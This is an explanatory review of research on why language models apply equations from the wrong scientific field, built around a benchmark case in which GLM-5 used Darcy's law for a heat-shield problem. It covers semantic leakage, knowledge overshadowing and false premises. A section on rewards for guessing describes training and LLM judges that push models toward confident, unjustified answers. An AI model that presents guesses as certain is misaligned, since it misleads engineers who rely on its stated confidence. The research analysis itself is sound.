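The best argument for keeping the name is that GLM-5 made up a soil foundation. Darcy's law is real, but the problem as Zheng and colleagues summarise it has no soil foundation, so the answer is unfaithful to the prompt. The answer also fits the definition in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), which treats hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that becomes visible in the output. The same paper excludes errors that can occur even when the internal model is correct. GPT-5.2's regime error could be one of these, if GPT-5.2 represented the flow correctly and then chose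 the wrong theory.

*Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) describes an even closer match, "input-conflicting hallucination", which is output that does not address what the user asked. In its example, a user asks how many times the letter "t" appears in "Artificial Intelligence", and the model describes the sub-fields of AI.

"Misapplication" describes what happened to the equations more accurately than "hallucination" does, and it is enough for regime errors. Answers like GLM-5's also invent a setting, so the name "domain hallucination" is worth keeping for them, as long as readers understand that the equation is real. An engineer checking the answer would find Darcy's law in any hydrology textbook.

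### Other meanings of the two terms

No other paper appears to pair "domain hallucination" with "context hallucination." Similar phrases are common but mean other things. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses "context-conflicting hallucination" for a model that contradicts itself in a long text or conversation. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), "context inconsistency" means output that conflicts with text supplied in the prompt, such as a passage about the Nile. Opus's answer need not involve either problem, since a solution could use the orifice equation consistently throughout and still be a context hallucination in Zheng and colleagues' sense.

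The term "domain-specific hallucination" is also easy to misread. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to cases such as a made-up summary of a company's finances, where the model uses the right field but gets the facts wrong.

### Errors that only look like domain hallucination

A domain hallucination uses an equation that is correct in another field, so searching other fields' textbooks for the equation can help distinguish it from an invented one. A made-up heat flux formula with an exponent that no one has ever published, for example, would be wrong in every field.

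A model can also answer the wrong part of a prompt. Suppose an engineer asks for (a) the pressure needed to push coolant through a porous wall and (b) the boundary condition in the air above it. If the model gives Darcy's law under (b), it has mixed up the questions but stayed in the right field, because Darcy's law is a suitable equation for (a).

Sometimes the fault lies in an ambiguous prompt. "Find the flow rate for injection through a porous layer" could come from a hydrologist, an oil engineer or a heat-shield designer, and it is reasonable to assume that Darcy's law applies. The model should ideally state which situation it has assumed, but choosing one of several sensible readings is not a hallucination.

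L4_0015 does not seem to be that kind of prompt. Zheng and colleagues use the phrase "ambiguous context" in their heading for the case, but they describe the problem as self-contained in the text. The system prompt specified heat-shield engineering and the problem was about a reacting boundary layer, so there was little reason to read it as a problem about soil. Giving the original Chinese prompt to a group of engineers from several fields could settle the matter. If many of them also used groundwater equations, the error would be due more to the wording than to the model.

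## How a few words can outweigh the rest of the problem

Two papers give mathematical accounts of how a few words in a prompt can outweigh the others. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's output as the combined result of many associations between words. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a common pattern and a rare one share most of their words.

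Neither paper tested the choice of a scientific field. Their experiments involved software packages, academic references, biographies, made-up events and strings of random tokens, so applying their formulas to the wall-injection problem is an extrapolation.

### How strongly a word points to an answer

Sun and colleagues start with a set of tokens that appear in a prompt in a fixed order, possibly with other tokens in between. The association strength Ψ between these tokens and an output is

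Ψ = log [P(output, given these words in the prompt) / P(output)]

P(output) is the base rate, the probability of the output averaged over all prompts people might write. If a model mentions Darcy's law in 1 of every 1,000 answers overall, but in 50 of every 1,000 when the prompt contains "porous", the ratio is 50 and the association strength is its natural logarithm, about 3.9. The strength is zero when the words make no difference and negative when they make the output less likely, as "hypersonic" presumably does for Darcy's law.

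In one of the paper's examples, Olmo-7B, a small model with public training data, was given a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name began with the token "El". The model chose Elton John, who is English, instead of Elvis Crespo, who would have been correct. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" made Elton John more likely, apparently because John wrote songs for the film. The sentence has no bearing on where the singer was born, and it denies a link to the film. Other researchers call this kind of influence semantic leakage.

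### Adding up the associations

A prompt contains many cues, and Sun and colleagues derive a simple rule for combining them:

log P(output, given the prompt) = log P(output) + Ψ₁ + Ψ₂ + …

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the rule amounts to multiplying the base rate by the ratio for each cue. For an output o and two cues a and b, Bayes' theorem gives

P(o | a, b) = P(o) × P(a, b | o) / P(a, b)

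If the cues occur independently of each other, both in general and among the prompts that lead to o, the fraction equals the product of P(a | o)/P(a) and P(b | o)/P(b). By Bayes' theorem, these two factors equal P(o | a)/P(o) and P(o | b)/P(o), which are the ratios inside the association strengths of a and b.

The wrong output is more likely than the right one when it has the higher total, including the base rate. The table applies this rule to the wall-injection problem. Its numbers are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

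| | Darcy's law | Wall balance (ρ_w v_w = ṁ_w) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| One cue | × 50 ("porous") | × 100 ("control volume") |
| Another cue | × 2 ("injection") | × 3 ("boundary layer") |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Here the model would choose Darcy's law in 10% of solutions, the wall balance in 3%, and some other equation in the remaining 87%. Another cue would help only to the extent that it favoured the wall balance, the right equation, over Darcy's law. If the phrase "conservation of mass" multiplied the wall balance's probability by 10 and left that of Darcy's law unchanged, the wall balance would lead by 30% to 10%. But books on groundwater use that phrase too, and if it also multiplied the probability of Darcy's law by 4, Darcy's law would still lead, by 40% to 30%.

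The wall balance has stronger cues in the table than Darcy's law, with a combined factor of 300 compared with 100, but Darcy's law is still the more likely output because its base rate is ten times higher. Sun and colleagues simplify their condition for an error by assuming that the two outputs have about the same base rate, which leaves only the association strengths to compare. With these numbers, the simplified condition would wrongly predict the wall balance. The assumption is doubtful even for the two singers, since Elton John is much more famous than Elvis Crespo. It is a poor fit here because Darcy's law is in any hydrology textbook, while the wall balance is a boundary condition found mainly in specialist ones.

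### Where the rule breaks down

The independence assumption rarely holds in real text. "Porous" and "medium" often occur together, so the second word adds little evidence once the first is present. If each word multiplied the probability of Darcy's law by 50, the rule would turn a starting probability of 0.001 into 0.001 × 50 × 50 = 2.5, which is impossible. The full rule also counts every ordered set of tokens in the prompt, so it counts "porous wall" as well as "porous" and "wall", even though "porous wall" cannot occur without the other two.

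Sun and colleagues describe this part of their work as an intuitive perspective, not a rigorous proof. They do prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can represent many different sets of tokens as nearly perpendicular vectors, and they take this as consistent with the independence assumption. But perpendicular vectors only let a network store associations separately. The words in people's prompts can still depend on one another. The researchers also chose the network's weights by hand for the proof, so it shows that a transformer could combine associations in this way, but not whether trained models do.

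The experiments give more direct support. Sun and colleagues took prompts that had already led Olmo-7B or Llama-70B to hallucinate, and used a search algorithm to find the tokens most responsible. They replaced the other tokens and checked whether the same hallucination came back. With only a quarter of the prompt kept, the hallucination still came back more than 20% of the time, even when random tokens filled the gaps. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o received a link to a research paper and summarised a different, much more famous one. It still named the famous paper when little more than fragments of the link remained.

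The associations also seem to come from the training data. For Olmo-7B, the researchers looked at the training documents that contained each trigger and measured what share also contained the hallucinated output. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination.

Their analysis of training in a simplified model of attention suggests why common associations outweigh rare ones. Training can adjust an association by at most an amount proportional to how often the words occur, multiplied by how far the model's prediction is from the true frequency. Suppose one phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 documents and the model's prediction is off by 0.1, while another appears in 1 of every 100,000 and the prediction is off by 0.9. The limit is about 11 times higher for the common phrase, even though the prediction for the rare one is much less accurate.

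These results make it plausible that a few words led GLM-5 to Darcy's law, but they do not show that those words were "porous" and "injection". Sun and colleagues had to test hundreds of altered prompts to find each trigger, whereas Zheng and colleagues inferred theirs from one answer.

### When a common pattern hides a rare one

Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a model fails to use a distinguishing detail and instead follows a more common pattern that shares the other words. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Both start with "Happy", and the next word determines the ending. If a model has been trained on the first phrase far more often, it may fail to use "Groundhog" and write "Year".

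They measure the effect with the relative hallucination rate R:

R = P(common answer, given the rare prompt) / P(common answer, given the common prompt)

If a model writes "Year" after 95% of prompts with "Happy New" and after 19% of prompts with "Happy Groundhog", R is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2. Dividing by 0.95 adjusts for how well the model has learned the common answer, because a model cannot misuse an answer it never learned.

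R depends on the logarithms of three quantities:

R = α log(P/P_c), R = β log(L/L_c), R = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the quantities with a subscript c are constants fitted to the data. Each formula describes what happens when one quantity changes and the other two stay fixed.

| Quantity | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity, P | Number of common examples in training for each rare one | 2 to 100 |
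| Length, L | Shared and distinguishing tokens together, divided by distinguishing tokens | 1 to 100 |
| Model size, S | Number of weights | 160 million to 13 billion |

Because the laws are logarithmic, raising P from 2 to 4 adds as much to R as raising it from 50 to 100. The effect of length, L, is also logarithmic. A prompt with 40 shared tokens and 2 distinguishing ones has L = (40 + 2)/2 = 21. With 8 distinguishing tokens, L = (40 + 8)/8 = 6, so the law gives a lower error rate. For a heat-shield problem, "the reacting boundary layer above an ablating heat shield" would therefore be better than "the boundary layer".

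The laws cannot hold for every value of P, because R would be negative below P_c and would eventually exceed 1 as P grew. An R above 1 would mean the model gives the common answer more often to the wrong prompt than to the right one.

### The training runs behind the laws

Zhang and colleagues could not count every way in which ordinary text expresses a fact, so they trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of tokens drawn at random from a model's vocabulary. This gave them exact control over P and L, and ruled out false statements in the training data as a cause of the errors. When they varied P or L, they kept the other at 5. The paper gives the dataset's size as 19.6 million tokens in the text but 1.96 million in a table. Either figure is small compared with Olmo's training data, which contain about 3 trillion tokens.

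The researchers then tested the laws on real sentences by fine-tuning existing models (training them further on a small dataset). They invented most of the facts so that the models could not have seen them before. In one set, five sentences about different events all had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul". A model might ignore the event and answer "Dubai" every time. Other sets covered dates, negation, logic and arithmetic. The laws fitted to the random tokens predicted the error rates on these tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%, so a prediction for a true rate of 50% would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

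That is a good result for laws fitted to meaningless strings, but the researchers built the tasks around pairs of patterns with a known P and L. The wall-injection problem has no such pair. Calculating P would require deciding which texts about seepage count as the common pattern, then counting them in GLM-5's training data. Calculating L would require the original prompt and a way to decide which of its words are shared. For example, "boundary" also appears in groundwater problems, so it distinguishes a heat shield from an aquifer only when followed by "layer".

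Zhang and colleagues also give examples from models trained on ordinary text. When they asked Olmo who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. The relevant positive statements outnumbered the negative ones in the training data by only about 1.6 to 1, so a pattern need not be overwhelmingly more common than its alternative to cause this kind of error.

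Another example is closer to domain hallucination. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a living cat shares a box with a radioactive substance, and the usual version gives it a 50% chance of survival. The researchers asked GPT-4o about a cat that was already dead when placed in the box. When the question was short, the model correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer prompt listed the box's contents, starting with "a dead cat", the model answered 50%. The familiar problem seems to have replaced the one in the prompt, much as groundwater replaced the heat shield.

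### Where the two accounts differ

Overshadowing fits the additive account as a case in which one association is much stronger than its rival, and Sun and colleagues list it among the errors their framework covers. But the two accounts differ on the effect of extra text. Words with no association to either answer change nothing under the additive rule, however many there are, whereas under the length law any shared token raises L and therefore the error rate.

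The dead-cat example cannot decide between the additive account and the length law, because the longer prompt also mentioned radioactive material, which is a cue for the usual answer. A better test would add neutral instructions, such as a request for SI units, to a heat-shield problem. If Darcy's law appeared in more answers as the instructions grew longer, that would favour the length law. Users need words that favour the right field under either account, but if the length law is correct, cutting irrelevant text should also help.

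### Larger models and the wall-injection problem

The size law is the hardest to reconcile with the wall-injection case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently, and that this merges rare facts into common patterns. GPT-5.2 is very likely far larger than 13 billion weights, although OpenAI has not published its size. If the law extended to today's leading models, GPT-5.2 should have been especially prone to treating the problem as one about groundwater, but it found the right equation and scored 100.

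One correct answer cannot refute a law about rates, because a model that used Darcy's law in 60% of attempts would still answer without it in the other 40%. The size law also compares models trained on the same data, whereas GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 had different training data and methods. A training set with more specialist engineering text would lower P, and long reasoning before the answer could help a model account for a detail it had at first missed.

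The rest of the benchmark suggests that any harm from size is smaller than its usual benefits. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but it sells Haiku as the smallest and Opus as the largest. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average rubric score of 62.8, Sonnet 4.5 71.8 and Opus 4.5 77.7. These scores combine many kinds of error, so overshadowing could have become more common while other mistakes became rarer.

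The size law also has weaker support than the laws for popularity and length. Five of the models in the training runs belong to one family, Pythia, and have up to 2.8 billion weights. The larger models all come from other families, so differences in design may account for part of the trend. Zhang and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit on how badly a model can do on the common pattern. The limit tightens as popularity and length increase, but it does not cover size. The wall-injection case is a reason not to extend the size law to current models, but it has little bearing on the other two.

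### Why the wrong answer sounds sure

A solution's wording gives little indication of how close the model came to choosing a different equation. "We apply Darcy's law" reads the same whether the model gave those words a probability of 0.99 or 0.40. Textbook solutions rarely mention rejected methods, so a model trained on them has few examples of doubt to follow.

In some cases, the wrong choice may have been much more likely than the right one. Sun and colleagues attribute overconfidence to a large gap between the strongest association for the wrong output and the strongest for the right one. If Darcy's law had a probability of 0.90 and the wall balance 0.01, the model would be 90 times as likely to choose Darcy's law. When the two associations are about equally strong, the model has a nearly even chance of choosing either, so another attempt may well be correct.

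#### Rewards for guessing

Training and testing can also discourage a model from expressing doubt. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers who optimise models for such tests encourage confident guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

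The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model would do better to abstain.

TPS-CalcBench has the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues warn that a plausible but unjustified answer is more dangerous than a refusal, yet their score for numerical answers groups missing answers with wrong ones. Their rubric gives the least weight to stating assumptions, the criterion on which every model did worst. They also found that their language model judge was slightly more generous than human markers about physical plausibility, which they link to the known tendency of such judges to reward well-organised answers whatever their content. If developers use similar judges in training,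 a neat derivation in the wrong field could receive a higher reward than a question about what the problem means.

Some evidence suggests that later training affects a model's confidence. After its initial training on text, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contrasts this with models that have had reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred outputs. The probabilities these models give can diverge from their accuracy.

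The incentive to guess explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it would guess Darcy's law. GLM-5 also may not have been unsure. Repeating the problem would help to show whether it was guessing or following one dominant association. In the paper's test, a model was asked for a person's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. GLM-5's equations should vary in a similar way if it was guessing, whereas Darcy's law should keep appearing if one association dominated.

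#### Building on an earlier mistake

Once a model has written "Darcy's law", those words become cues too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "soil" had a probability of 0.002 in an answer to the original problem, and that the phrase "Darcy's law" multiplied it by 100, to 0.2. After "soil", terms such as "hydraulic conductivity" would also become more likely. Sun and colleagues explain snowballing errors this way. The explanation would also fit GLM-5's answer, which mentioned Darcy's law before soil.

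*PHRBENCH* (2026) measured how models respond to a false statement in their input. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. The researchers added a truthful passage to each question, then made 3,900 further versions with one false claim in the passage. They tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier, collecting ten answers to each prompt. On average, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower when the passage contained a false claim than when it was truthful.

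They also sorted the responses by whether the model accepted the false claim, worked around it or corrected it. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, truthful passage | Accuracy, false passage | Accepted | Worked around | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | 44.7 | 41.1 | 55.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 33.5 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2 | 47.4 | 33.2 | 27.7 | 39.1 |
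| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 31.9 | 40.7 | 46.4 | 12.9 |

GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy of all 18 models, 16.9 points, and rarely corrected the false claim. Qwen3-235B corrected it about ten times as often but still lost 10.8 points. Correcting the claim did not guarantee a right answer. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate of doing both, but it corrected the claim and answered correctly in only 24.9% of its responses.

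*PHRBENCH* concludes that larger models are more vulnerable, which would agree with the size law. But the evidence is mixed once we account for how accurate each model was with truthful passages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the drop in accuracy doubled from 4 to 8 points, but accuracy with truthful passages more than doubled too, so both models lost about 15% to 16% of their correct answers. In the newer Qwen3 family, the share lost grew with size, from about 5% to 19%.

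The kind of false claim also mattered. Outdated scientific theories did little harm, and models kept about 98% of their accuracy. False statements about the conditions of the problem did the most harm. GLM-5's soil foundation is closer to the second kind, since it misdescribes the situation but not the laws of physics.

However, the researchers wrote the false claims and put them in the prompt, where a model may reasonably treat them as information from the user. A model might be more or less willing to doubt its own text. Liao and colleagues came closer to testing this by planting errors in a model's opening step. Those errors reduced accuracy far more, though the tests used contest mathematics and small models.

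*PHRBENCH* also estimated the models' uncertainty about each next token, averaged over the response. In 13 of the 18 models, this uncertainty was lower with the false passages than with the truthful ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.319 to 0.151, while accuracy dropped by 6.5 points. A mistaken premise can therefore make the text that follows more predictable, so a smooth derivation from Darcy's law to hydraulic conductivity doesn't show that the law applies to the problem.

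## Experiments in which irrelevant words or sentence patterns steer the answer

Researchers have added or altered words that should not matter in a prompt and compared the models' outputs. Their tasks were simpler than the wall-injection problem, and most of their prompts were only a sentence or two long. In the one experiment that asked for equations, suggestive words helped most of the models. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the wording of the wall-injection problem to see whether GLM-5's answer would change.

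### Semantic leakage

GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for this influence of an irrelevant concept in the prompt on the meaning of the output.

The researchers wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control prompt that left out the concept, such as "He works as a". Thirteen models from OpenAI and Meta completed both, usually ten times at each of four levels of randomness. Software compared the meaning of each answer with the concept. The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the full prompt was closer to the concept than the control answer, with ties counting as half. A model that ignored the concept would score 50%.

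Every model's leak rate was above the 50% expected by chance, ranging from 61% to 86% depending on the model and the software that measured similarity. If the concept decided half of the comparisons and chance decided the other half, the rate would be 50% + 25% = 75%, so a rate of 75% does not mean that the concept affected three-quarters of the answers. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also compared the answers. Their judgments gave the largest Llama 3 model a rate of 66.7%, a little below the software's 71% to 77%.

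The prompts with idioms come closest to the problem of trigger words. In one, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak and stayed at home the next day because she had hurt her "ankle", the word GPT-4 supplied to complete the prompt. The context made it clear that "cold feet" meant nerves, but the literal meaning may still have influenced the choice of injury, although people often hurt their ankles, so this example proves little by itself. Similarly, a model could correctly interpret "injection" as gas entering a boundary layer and still become more likely to write about fuel injectors.

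Leakage also occurred outside English. Human judges found leakage rates between 70.6% and 78.4% in GPT-4o's answers to prompts in Chinese, in Hebrew and in mixtures of each with English. The effect therefore can't be ruled out just because the wall-injection problem is worded in Chinese.

These prompts differ from a technical problem mainly in having no right answer. A man who likes yellow can have any job, so even a weak association can determine which job the model writes. The wall-injection problem, by contrast, has one governing equation, and several words in the problem indicate which equation it is. The experiment shows that irrelevant associations affect the output, but not that they can overcome strong evidence for a different answer.

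#### Smaller and larger models

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using the original prompts and 720 new ones about colours. On the colour prompts, the smallest model had a leak rate of 61%, and the others ranged from 66% to 80%. The 3-billion-weight model had the highest rates, mostly because it repeated words from the prompt. For example, after a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too.

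The smallest model leaked less partly because it made less use of the prompt. It wrote that the woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house was described as charcoal black or emerald green. A low leak rate is therefore not always a good sign. A model has to be sensitive to its prompt to use informative words such as "hypersonic" or "boundary layer", and that same sensitivity makes it susceptible to misleading ones.

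The effect of model size is also uncertain. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) studied a related behavior, in which models add emotional language unrelated to the input. This behavior was weaker in larger models of the same family, and instructions in the prompt did not remove it.

### When the concept belongs to someone else

A model might treat a liking for yellow as a real clue about the man's character, and so about his job. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation by giving the preference to a different person. They wrote three versions of a prompt for each of 246 concepts, such as koalas. In the first version, "he" likes koalas and the model has to name his favourite food. In the second, both sentences are about Henry. In the third, Henry likes koalas but the model has to name Michael's favourite food.

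All nine models still leaked when the concept belonged to someone else, and four leaked more than they did when it belonged to the same person. Eight were small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The presence of a concept therefore seems to be enough to steer the answer, though the names don't rule out one other explanation. Writers rarely put unrelated sentences side by side, so a model may reasonably take Henry's koalas as a hint about the rest of the story. The words in a technical problem are usually relevant too.

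The researchers also tested 124 concepts with gender stereotypes. For example, a person either shopped at a cosmetics store or walked past one, and the model had to give the person's likely gender. "Female" answers rose from 14.2% with a neutral sentence to 34.8% when concepts stereotypically linked with women were only part of the scene. Across all the concepts, the shift towards the stereotype when the concept was only part of the scene was 73% as large as when the person took part in the activity.

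For four of the models, Chen and colleagues also measured the probabilities of male and female words immediately after the first sentence. The natural log of their ratio moved towards the stereotype by an average of 0.81 when the person took part and 0.66 when the person did not, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 2.2 and 1.9. Each log shift is roughly the difference between the strength of the concept's association with one gender and with the other.

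In the wall-injection problem, "porous" would describe the wall, while the question is about the gas above it. These results suggest that the word could make Darcy's law more likely even if the model distinguished the wall from the gas. But an effect of this size would matter only if Darcy's law and the wall balance were already close in probability. If the wall balance were 99 times as likely as Darcy's law, doubling the odds of Darcy's law would raise its probability from 1% to about 2%. A technical term may have a much stronger effect than a passing mention of a shop, but no one has measured it. Chen and colleagues kept their prompts short because long texts contain many cues whose effects are hard to separate.

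### How much freedom the task allows

How much a secret word leaks into a model's writing depends heavily on the task. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them not to mention or hint at it. Each model wrote a story, an essay on a topic of its choice or a joke. It then read two texts written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. The table shows the percentage of correct picks. Guessing would give 50%.

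| Model | Story | Five-paragraph essay | Short joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 53.3 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but many contained related themes. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. GPT-5.4 scored below 50% on stories, which is worse than chance.

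The short jokes did not reveal the secret word because models tended to tell the same ones every time. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. The essays were almost as long as the stories, so length does not explain why only Llama's essays revealed the word. Holtzman and West attribute the difference to the rigid structure of an essay.

This is the best evidence here against applying the leakage results to engineering. A standard derivation is more like a stock joke than a story, and a model that knows it well may reproduce it regardless of the other words in the prompt. The comparison to jokes is weaker when the model knows no standard derivation, since more than one equation may seem plausible.

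A technical problem, however, contains no instruction to disregard "porous". When the researchers left out the instruction to keep the word secret, the success rate on stories rose to between 97% and 100% for four of the five models but stayed at 78% for Opus. Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message, where a technical problem would normally appear, also raised the rate for every model.

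### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Sentence form can also be a cue. Exercises in one field may often begin the same way, and a model could learn to associate that form with the field. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such associations and measured their effect.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples about people, places, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed order of parts of speech. For instance, a sentence about a place and its country stated that one "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. The researchers tested the models on the original wording and four variations. They also tested facts from one area in sentence patterns from another, for example by putting a place and its country into the pattern for artistic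 genres.

The table shows accuracy for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights. The examples come from a simpler question that the paper uses to illustrate the five wordings.

| Wording | Example | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
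| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the model's accuracy fell by more than half when the facts appeared in a sentence pattern from another area. The smaller models' accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51. Within an area, antonyms lowered accuracy no more than synonyms did, so the models seem to have relied little on what those words meant.

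In the paper's best-known example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This was not typical, since accuracy with random words was only 0.13 to 0.24 in the three models, even when the pattern was the right one. The word "Paris" may also be enough to suggest "France" without the pattern.

The experiment's design explains part of the drop between areas. Shaib and colleagues used neutral sentences that stated only that two things were related. If the training data contained both a person's birthplace and occupation, the sentence pattern might have been the only clue to which one to give. In that case, a model that learned to follow the pattern was using the best clue available. In a real engineering problem, the wording specifies what to find, so a model would have to follow the pattern despite the wording to make the same error.

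#### Tests on GPT-4o and Llama 4

The researchers also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used three tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training examples: judging the mood of tweets, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and writing summaries. The table shows accuracy on the tweets and the sentence pairs when the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms.

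| Model | Tweets, own pattern | Tweets, other pattern | Sentence pairs, own pattern | Sentence pairs, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about half on both tweets and sentence pairs, while Llama-4-Maverick's hardly changed. But with antonyms, Llama's accuracy on tweets dropped from 0.67 to 0.22. Shaib and colleagues list Llama among the affected models in their abstract, but in their results they interpret its scores as a sign of memorisation.

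These tests are weaker evidence than the training experiment. The researchers did not know which patterns each model had seen with which task, so they counted a pattern as the task's own if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. A model will probably answer a slightly reworded question correctly if it got the original right, and may well fail again if it didn't, so some gap would appear even if the model had learned no link between patterns and subjects. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

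Applying this work to the wall-injection problem would require the problem's original sentences, which Zheng and colleagues do not quote. It would also require evidence that one field uses that sentence pattern much more than others do. "Derive the boundary condition", for example, could begin an exercise in groundwater, aerodynamics or electromagnetism.

### When names lead to the right equation

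Words that suggest a field are usually useful. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to discover 26 scientific equations by experiment. A model repeatedly chose values for the variables and received the result, until it proposed a formula. The variables had either abstract names, such as A, B and C, or their usual abbreviations, such as v for velocity and m for mass. In some runs the prompt also gave the variables' full names.

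The table shows how many of the 26 equations four of the seven models found.

| Model | A, B, C | Usual abbreviations | Abbreviations and full names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The abbreviations alone helped every model except Llama-3.1-8B. For three models not in the table, the paper gives inconsistent figures, but all of them show an improvement. Telling GPT-4o what A, B and C stood for raised its total from 15 to 21, so the benefit did not come only from familiar letters.

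This is the only experiment here in which models had to produce an equation. It suggests that field-specific words make models more likely to propose familiar formulas, which helps when the familiar formula is correct. The same words could also mislead a model. In one example, the paper labels m·g·h as gravitational force, but m·g·h is potential energy and the force is m·g. A model that relied on the label would propose m·g, which would not fit the data.

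The wall-injection problem has no data that could expose a wrong formula in this way. A model that started from Darcy's law could catch the mistake only by comparing the equation with the wording of the problem. Removing every suggestive word would not be a good solution, because some of them, such as "boundary layer" and "control volume", suggest the right discipline.

### Technical words with several meanings

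"Resistance" can mean the survival of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic, or opposition to an electric current. In *Aynaz*, Islam (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could tell such meanings apart. Aynaz is a reading program that explains a word as the surrounding document uses it. It gives the model the document's title, opening and field, nearby sentences, and related passages.

The model chose the right meaning for 91 of 93 ambiguous words from eight fields. It took "cell" to mean a form of the bacterium in a study of infected cells, and it took a "positive" shock to mean a beneficial one in an economics paper. Neither wrong meaning came from another discipline. Islam also compared 135 pairs in which the same term appeared in documents from two fields, and the model explained both uses correctly in 131 of them.

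Accuracy would probably be lower on new documents, because Islam revised the instructions using the same test cases. The model gave the right meanings in 104 of 116 pairs with the original instructions and in 114 with the revised ones, which tell it to follow the nearby sentence even when that sentence departs from the document's topic. The grading also depended on another language model, which judged the meaning of two words differently when it ran on a different server setup.

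The result makes it unlikely that current models generally confuse the fields of technical words when they have plenty of context. But Aynaz identifies the field beforehand and asks the model directly for a word's meaning. A model solving a problem does not have to define "injection" before it writes an equation, so it might use the wrong equation even if it would give the right definition when asked.

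Training in one field can also change how a model interprets words. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. Both models classified terms in patient records as jargon or not. The terms included everyday words with a medical meaning, such as "tears" in a muscle. The general model was right 58.8% of the time and the medical model 53.1%, while random guessing would score 50%.

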